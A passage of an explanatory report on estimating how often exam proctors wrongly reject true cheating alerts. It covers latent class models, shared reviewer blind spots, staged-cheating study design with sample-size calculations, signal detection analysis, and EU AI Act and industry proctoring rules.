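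Wrongful rejections are easier to audit because they can occur only among the alerts. The provider in the example would have to investigate 74 rejected alerts, 8 of them true, instead of searching for 20 copiers among 9,821 sessions. It could also sample some kinds of rejected alert at a higher rate, such as those with high detector scores, as long as it records the rates and corrects for them.

The audit should use the same standard of evidence for every alert. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray and those who tested negative a follow-up phone call, but 181 patients who tested negative also had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used only the X-rays and corrected for the missing ones, a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported. An exam provider would make the same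 mistake if it investigated accepted alerts thoroughly but only had a second proctor watch the recordings for rejected ones.

### Estimating errors from disagreement

If a provider has no independent evidence, it can ask several proctors to review the same alerts and fit a latent class model to their decisions. The model treats the truth about each alert as a hidden category. A common method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a rough estimate of which alerts are true, for example from a majority vote. It uses that estimate to calculate each proctor's error rates, then re-estimates which alerts are true, giving more weight to reliable proctors. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

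Proctors' error rates can be estimated without a perfect reference only if their decisions contain enough information. Two proctors can produce four combinations of verdicts: both accept, both reject, only the first rejects, or only the second rejects. The shares of these combinations add up to 100 percent, so they provide three independent facts. But there are five unknowns, which are the share of alerts that are true and, for each proctor, the shares of true alerts and of false alerts that the proctor rejects. Adding proctors or groups of test takers changes the number of facts and unknowns.

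| Proctors per alert | Groups of test takers | Independent facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

The top row shows the situation with Duolingo's real alerts, where one rejection rate had to account for three unknowns. The row with two groups shows the solution Hui and Walter proposed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). The second group doubles the number of facts but adds only one unknown, its own share of true cases, provided that each reviewer has the same error rates in both groups. The groups must also have different shares of true cases. Even then, the equations have a second solution in which true and false cases are swapped, so researchers have to assume that the reviewers do better than chance.

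Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 3 percent of the first group and 72 percent of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. In 362 sanatorium patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The close match is encouraging, particularly because both tests rely on a skin reaction and could easily have failed on the same patients.

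Finding suitable groups is harder in proctoring. Test takers from two regions may well copy at different rates, but Belzak and colleagues found that proctors' decisions also vary with nationality, so the error rates would probably differ too. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead uses groups with different model scores. A provider could compare alerts just above the detector's threshold with those far above it. But someone who copies a whole answer probably gets a higher score than someone who copies one sentence, and is also easier to catch on video, so error rates would probably differ between these groups as well.

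### Reviewers with the same blind spots

These models need the two tests to be independent, meaning that among cases with the same true status, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable if the tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two proctors who watch the same video are more like two doctors who look at the same X-ray, and both will probably miss copying that happens off camera.

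Suppose two proctors review 1,000 alerts, of which 800 are true. Each rejects 10 percent of the true alerts, or 80. If their mistakes are independent, they both reject the same 8. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they might both reject the same 64. For simplicity, assume that both proctors always reject the 200 false alerts and that the researchers know this. That leaves three unknowns and three facts from which to estimate them.

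| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 648 | 704 |
| Only the first rejects | 72 | 16 |
| Only the second rejects | 72 | 16 |
| Both reject | 208 | 264 |
| Estimated number of false alerts | 200 | 264 |
| Estimated rate of wrongful rejection | 10% | 2.2% |

The model estimates the first proctor's error rate from the 720 alerts that the second accepted, all of which must be true. If the proctors make mistakes independently, the first rejects 72 of these, which gives the correct rate of 10 percent. If they share blind spots, the first rejects only 16, which gives a rate of 2.2 percent. The model then wrongly classifies as false the 64 true alerts that both proctors rejected, so each proctor's error rate appears to be less than a quarter of its true value. Reviewing more alerts or adding a third proctor with the same blind spots would not correct the estimate.

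This has happened with real data. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a survey in which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three different ways. The researchers also had the university's records, so they could compare the model's estimates with the truth.

| Question | Graduates with a D or F who did not report it | Latent class estimate |
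|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or an F? | 26% | 2% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59% | 45% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25% | 1% |

The model correctly identified the second question as the worst, but it missed nearly all the errors on the other two. Many people who concealed or forgot a bad grade evidently did so both times, and the model counted their consistent answers as true. A provider could therefore use a latent class model to find its least reliable proctors, but should not trust the error rates it estimates.

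Spencer, building on work by Uebersax, shows that under fairly common conditions these models make reviewers look more accurate than they are. The true rate of wrongful rejection is then at least as high as the estimate, apart from chance variation. Spencer warns that this may not hold if some cases are harder than others, as is certainly the case with exam recordings.

Spencer also discusses a study by Gastwirth and Sinclair of 411 American trials for burglary and auto theft, in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. They used the two crimes as the two groups in Hui and Walter's method, and estimated that juries acquitted 19 percent of guilty defendants, while judges would have acquitted 1 percent. But the judge and jury had heard the same evidence. Spencer notes that "guilty" can mean either that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proves it. A model based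 only on verdicts will tend to measure whether the evidence proves guilt. Applied to proctors' decisions, it will tend to separate suspicious-looking recordings from innocent-looking ones, and so classify test takers who hide their copying well as honest.

Duolingo's copy-typing detector and its proctors come closer to using unrelated evidence, because the detector uses keystroke timings and the proctors mostly use video. Researchers could compare the detector's results with the decisions of proctors who had not seen them. However, like Caveon's tests, this would show only how often unaided proctors miss copying, not how often proctors reject a true alert.

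### Models that allow for shared mistakes

Researchers can relax the assumption of independence by giving each case a hidden difficulty that affects all the reviewers. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested this on simulated patients, each with results from five tests. When the tests shared errors, a model that assumed independence gave biased results. Allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly, even when the tests were independent, so they recommend allowing for it by default. However, one of their five tests was independent of the other four, whereas no proctor is independent of the others when they all watch the same video.

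Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that when they knew which tests shared errors, models that allowed for this dependence were much less biased than models that didn't. When they didn't know and the pattern was complex, the models often failed to reach a stable answer. An exam provider can safely assume that its proctors miss some of the same misconduct, but it doesn't know how much.

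We can't tell this from the proctors' decisions either. In the right-hand column of the example, there are 800 true alerts, and two proctors with shared blind spots each wrongly reject 10 percent of them. The column would look the same if there were 736 true alerts and each proctor independently rejected 2.2 percent of them, so no analysis of the decisions alone can distinguish the two cases.

With more reviewers, researchers can check whether a model fits the data, but *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, reports difficulties with these checks. A better fit can also be misleading. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI systems that classify administrative texts, found that adding a hidden "hard" category to its model improved the fit slightly, but cautions that this does not show the category represents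 difficulty.

### Expert panels and AI judges

A provider may instead ask a panel of experts to decide the disputed cases. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. A panel reduces the risk from any one person's mistakes. If three experts each miss 10 percent of true alerts independently, the majority misses only about 3 percent. But if all three miss the same 8 percent of true alerts and the rest of their mistakes are independent, the majority misses about 8 percent.

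Panels are more useful for testing software than for testing proctors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares automated methods for judging whether an AI agent did its job. Its human annotators, who did not see the automated verdicts, judged separately whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly and whether it followed company policy. A panel of proctors could likewise judge separately whether the test taker probably copied and whether the recording shows a violation. The panel's judgments would be independent of the detector, but not of other proctors who had watched the same recording.

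Researchers who use several AI systems to judge other AI systems face similar problems. When the judges' mistakes are independent, weighting their votes statistically can help a lot. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports a simulation with six judges in which weighting raised accuracy from 60 percent under a simple majority vote to 73 percent. *Counting Under Disagreement* warns that, with real judges, a model with no outside reference "recovers at best the readers' consensus".

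Many researchers therefore add a small number of cases with labels they trust. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two AI classifiers, which were too few to determine the unknowns, so it used 400 human-labeled examples as a starting point. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that such labels are usually more useful for correcting all the judges than for choosing the best ones. An exam provider could use trusted labels in the same way, but only if the labeled cases include copiers whom proctors tend to miss.

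### Reporting a range

When the assumptions are doubtful, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate. In the example with shared blind spots, the 736 alerts that at least one proctor accepted were all true, and both proctors rejected the other 264. Each proctor therefore wrongly rejected between 2.2 percent of the true alerts, if all 264 were false, and 28 percent, the proctors' overall rejection rate, if all 264 were true.

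A random audit could narrow this range considerably. If investigators checked 50 of the 264 alerts and established that 12 were true, the estimated rate of wrongful rejection would be about 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 14 percent. The investigators would need evidence that the proctors did not have.

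## Designing a study that measures wrongful rejection

To measure wrongful rejection, researchers need true alerts that the detector raised itself, false alerts for comparison, and reviewers who treat both as ordinary work. Belzak and colleagues recommend that future studies use verified cases of misconduct, but they do not describe a design. The design below estimates how often an exam provider's reviewers reject true copy-typing alerts and tests whether revised guidelines change that rate. Its sample sizes and other calculations do not come from any published proctoring study.

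### The design, step by step

The researchers recruit volunteers to take the exam at home on the provider's usual system, and randomly assign some to copy and the rest to work honestly. Because the researchers know who was told to copy, they don't have to judge reviewers by reviewers' own verdicts. Random assignment also prevents people who like the idea of cheating from choosing to be the copiers. Copiers who receive a valid score get a bonus, which gives them a reason to hide their copying that volunteers in mock exams usually lack.

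Some volunteers won't follow their instructions, so the researchers have to check. They can store the text each copier was supposed to type and compare it with the answer the copier submitted. An extra camera, whose footage the reviewers never see, can show whether the volunteers told not to cheat worked alone.

The researchers then fix the label of every session, and the rules for excluding sessions, before reviewers see any of them. Otherwise they might decide after a rejection that the volunteer had not copied. If reviewers reject 14 of 140 true alerts, the wrongful rejection rate is 10 percent. Excluding five of those 14 alerts as unconvincing would lower the rate to 6.7 percent (9 of 135).

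Researchers can put the sessions of real cheats, exposed by independent evidence, through the same review, provided that those sessions also triggered an alert and the recordings don't look out of date. Real cheats had something to lose, so their sessions help check whether the volunteers' acting was realistic. The researchers should report these results separately, because cheats who get exposed are not typical of all cheats.

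Next, the provider runs its detector on every session and keeps only the alerts that the detector itself raises. Suppose 1,000 volunteers copy and the detector flags 410 of them, in line with the 41 percent sensitivity that Niu and colleagues reported. If reviewers reject 41 of these alerts, the wrongful rejection rate is 10 percent. The other 590 sessions are excluded because they produced no alert to reject. Counting them as rejections would give a rate of 63 percent, which mixes the detector's misses with the reviewers' mistakes.

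Planting alerts on those 590 sessions could inflate the measured rate of wrongful rejection, although it would more than double the sample. The copiers in these sessions typed in a way that the detector classifies as ordinary writing, and they may look more natural on video too. If reviewers rejected 30 percent of these planted alerts, the combined rate would be 22 percent, more than twice the true rate for alerts that occur in practice. The 590 sessions are still useful for measuring the detector's sensitivity.

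The study also needs honest sessions that trigger an alert. Without them, a reviewer who accepted every alert would have a perfect record, just as one who rejected every alert would have had in Duolingo's planted-alert experiment. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it takes about 100 honest volunteers to produce one false alert. At the regional rates Niu and colleagues published, it would take about 36 in Eastern Asia and 435 in Northern America. Researchers could save a lot of work by first giving volunteers a supervised five-minute writing task and then inviting only those whose honest typing triggered the detector to take the whole exam, since many of them would presumably trigger it again.

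To compare the guidelines, the researchers randomly divide the reviewers into two groups that work during the same weeks, one with the old guidelines and one with the revised ones. Unlike Duolingo's comparison of winter and July, running both groups at the same time keeps other changes over time from affecting the result. Assigning reviewers is better than assigning individual alerts, because someone who has read the revised guidelines can't forget them when the next alert calls for the old ones. For the same reason, the two groups should not discuss cases with each other.

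Each study recording goes to one randomly chosen reviewer in each group. Because both groups review the same recordings, neither gets easier cases, and the study needs half as many volunteers as it would with separate recordings for each group.

The reviewers must not know which sessions belong to the study, or they may watch more carefully than usual. They can agree in advance to occasional hidden tests, as airport screeners do. The provider should add the test cases slowly so that true alerts don't become much more common.

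Researchers need to report the results of a staged study separately for each method of copying, because they choose the mix of methods in the study and don't know the mix among real cheats.

### How many sessions the study needs

Estimating a single rate takes fairly few cases. If the true rate of wrongful rejection is 10 percent, the number of true alerts needed to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, is:

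n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 140

Comparing two sets of guidelines takes many more. Suppose that the revised guidelines raise the rate from 9 to 13 percent, as happened at Duolingo if every real alert was true. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number of true alerts each group must review is then:

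n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 960

Only 41 percent of the staged sessions are likely to trigger an alert, so the researchers need about 2,300 of them per group.

| Aim | True alerts | Staged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a rate of 10% to within 5 points | 140 | 340 |
| Estimate a rate of 10% to within 2 points | 860 | 2,100 |
| Detect a rise from 10% to 20% | 200 per group | 490 per group |
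| Detect a rise from 9% to 13% | 960 per group | 2,300 per group |
| Detect a rise from 4.4% to 6.6% | 1,700 per group | 4,100 per group |

The bottom row shows the rise at Duolingo if 10 percent of its real alerts were false and its proctors treated them like planted ones. If both groups review the same recordings, the numbers per group are also the study totals. These numbers would roughly double if the detector caught only 20 percent of the staged copying.

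The false alerts add fewer reviews but require more volunteers. It takes about 84 false alerts per group to detect a change as large as the one for Duolingo's planted alerts, whose rejection rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. Without prior screening, that means about 8,400 honest sessions.

All these figures treat every decision as independent, although each reviewer makes many of them. The usual correction multiplies the sample by:

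1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of study alerts each reviewer judges, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between reviewers. Belzak and colleagues don't report this share. If it is 5 percent and each reviewer judges 20 true alerts, the multiplier is 1.95. The study then needs about 1,870 true alerts per group instead of 960, which requires about 4,600 staged sessions.

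Adding alerts cannot make up for too few reviewers. With a ρ of 5 percent, a group of fewer than 48 reviewers would never reach 80 percent power, however many alerts each judged. A smaller provider could start all its reviewers on the old guidelines, measure their rejection rates, and then switch a randomly chosen half to the revised ones. Comparing each reviewer's decisions before and after the switch removes the effect of lasting differences in strictness, and the half who didn't switch show how rejection rates would have changed without it.

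A study this large also changes the mix of alerts that reviewers see. In the earlier example, a provider has 41 true and 99 false alerts per 10,000 sessions. If 960 staged alerts go to each group over half a million real sessions, the share of alerts that are true rises from 29 to about 45 percent. A provider with fewer sessions would have to run the study for longer or choose a less ambitious aim.

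### Better judgment or more caution

When reviewers start rejecting more false alerts, they may be judging better, being more cautious, or both. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology for decisions based on uncertain evidence, can separate these two effects.

The theory assumes that each recording leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer accepts the alert if this suspicion passes a cutoff. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both false and true alerts, with the same width but a higher average for true alerts.

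The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reviewer can distinguish true alerts from false ones. The position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the decision criterion. A higher criterion means a more cautious reviewer, who needs more suspicion before accepting an alert. If H is the share of true alerts that the reviewer accepts and F is the share of false alerts that the reviewer accepts, then:

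d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who accepts 84 percent of true alerts and 16 percent of false ones has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. Another who accepts 50 percent of true alerts and 2 percent of false ones also has a d′ of about 2, but a criterion of about 1. Both are about equally good at telling true alerts from false ones, but the second, more cautious reviewer wrongly rejects half of the true alerts.

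For Duolingo's planted alerts, F fell from 50 percent in winter to 29 percent in July. H is unknown because nobody knows which real alerts were true. If all of them were, H fell from 91 to 87 percent, d′ rose from 1.34 to 1.68, and the criterion rose from −0.67 to −0.29. The proctors would then have become better at telling true alerts from false ones and more cautious about accepting them, although a negative criterion means they still leaned toward accepting.

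Other assumptions about the real alerts give different results.

| Assumption about real alerts | d′, winter → July | Criterion, winter → July |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 1.34 → 1.68 | −0.67 → −0.29 |
| 10% false in both periods | 1.70 → 2.06 | −0.85 → −0.48 |
| 10% false in winter, none in July | 1.70 → 1.68 | −0.85 → −0.29 |
| 10% false in both periods, and rejected half as often as planted ones | 0.79 → 0.88 | −1.07 → −0.81 |

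The proctors became more cautious under all four assumptions, but their ability to tell true alerts from false ones may have improved a lot, a little or not at all. Even if every real alert was true, chance still leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a rise in d′ of between about 0 and 0.7.

The formula for d′ also assumes bell curves, which don't fit the earlier account in which proctors accept every real alert with a visibly suspicious recording and treat the other 18 percent like planted alerts. In that account, the revised guidelines only make proctors reject more clean-looking recordings, whether or not the person cheated. Proctors are no better at recognizing cheats, but if every real alert is true, d′ still rises from about 1.34 to 1.68.

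Researchers can test for this by asking reviewers not only to accept or reject each alert but also to rate how suspicious the recording looks, for example from 1 to 6. They can then calculate H and F at every cutoff on the scale and plot one curve for each group of reviewers. If the curves coincide, the revised guidelines changed only how cautious the reviewers were. If the curve for the revised guidelines is higher, those reviewers can catch more cheats while accusing the same number of honest people. The provider should add the rating to every review well before the study begins, so that the new question doesn't reveal the study or change how reviewers work during it.

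### Cheaper designs

Few providers could stage thousands of sessions. Three smaller studies would each answer part of the question.

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts only, with reviewers randomly assigned to old or revised guidelines | Whether the guidelines change the rejection rate | Whether the additional rejections are wrong |
| Blind second review of rejected alerts | How often another reviewer would have accepted the alert | Which reviewer is right, and what both miss |
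| Planted false alerts and about 140 staged true ones | A rough rate for each kind of mistake | How reviewers treat the detector's own false alerts, and whether guidelines have a small effect |

Randomly assigning the guidelines adds almost no work, because reviewers have to judge the real alerts anyway. Both groups would have the same share of true alerts, apart from chance, but the provider still wouldn't know whether any additional rejections were correct.

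In a blind second review, the provider mixes rejected alerts with new ones and sends them to reviewers who don't know about the earlier decision. Duolingo's proctors accepted 29 percent of planted alerts even under the revised guidelines. If 100 rejected alerts were all false, a second reviewer might still accept as many as 29, and the provider could mistake these for wrongful rejections. A reviewer could also reject all 100 even if some were true, because people who watch the same video tend to miss the same things. A second review is therefore more useful for choosing which cases to investigate by other means than for estimating the rate of wrongful rejection.

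Of the three designs, combining planted alerts with a small staged set gives the most useful information for the effort. It takes about 340 staged sessions and measures both H and F, so the provider learns roughly how many cheats its reviewers release and can tell good judgment from a habit of rejecting every alert. With 140 true and 170 planted alerts, it would estimate d′ to within about 0.35. That is precise enough to distinguish good reviewers from poor ones, but not to confirm an improvement like the one Duolingo may have had.

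### Legal and industry requirements

The European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk any AI system intended to detect prohibited behavior by students during tests at educational and vocational training institutions. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to override its output and remaining aware that they may rely on it too much.

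Neither article sets a maximum error rate. The accuracy requirement applies to the AI system, so a provider could apparently meet it by publishing its detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, without measuring what reviewers do with the alerts. Article 14 mentions overreliance, which planted false alerts can reveal, but not the opposite mistake of dismissing a correct alert.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets December 2, 2027 as the starting date for this category. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private exam company could therefore keep an unchanged detector outside the rules indefinitely.

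The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that analyzes keystrokes and software that checks recordings after a remote exam as high-risk. A copy-typing detector fits this description. It is less clear whether the category covers a stand-alone test such as Duolingo's. The draft's definition of educational institutions includes non-formal ones that issue certificates, but a company that only tests people may not count as one.

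The draft exempts software that a proctor uses to confirm or deny an existing suspicion, and gives the example of software that looks for unusual keystroke patterns. The European Commission reasons that this software only improves the result of work a person has already done. But a proctor who correctly suspects copying may still drop the case because the software finds nothing. Searching one student's typing for signs of cheating also looks a lot like profiling, and another passage in the draft classes educational systems that profile people as high-risk in every case, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption.

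In fall 2024, the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) and the National College Testing Association (NCTA) published voluntary standards for online proctoring, which NCTA calls the industry's first. Their public-comment draft from earlier that year, *Assessment Industry Standards and Best Practices for the Online Observation of Tests*, uses "proctor" only for someone who watches an exam live, and "auditor" for someone who reviews the recording afterwards, as Duolingo's proctors do.

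The draft requires companies that supply proctors or auditors to have a process for monitoring and auditing their work. The accompanying notes give the purpose as promoting consistency and confirming compliance with procedures, neither of which guarantees accuracy. For the AI, the draft requires evidence that the provider has trained and tested the system to reduce bias, and a process for people to review its decisions.

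Organizations that rely on exam scores can more easily ask for wrongful rejections to be measured. For live proctoring, ATP and NCTA recommend contracts that cover proctors' performance metrics and any audit rights, and they note that these organizations may want to do their own audits. A university could use such a contract to require a few staged cases each year and a separate count of the true alerts that reviewers rejected.
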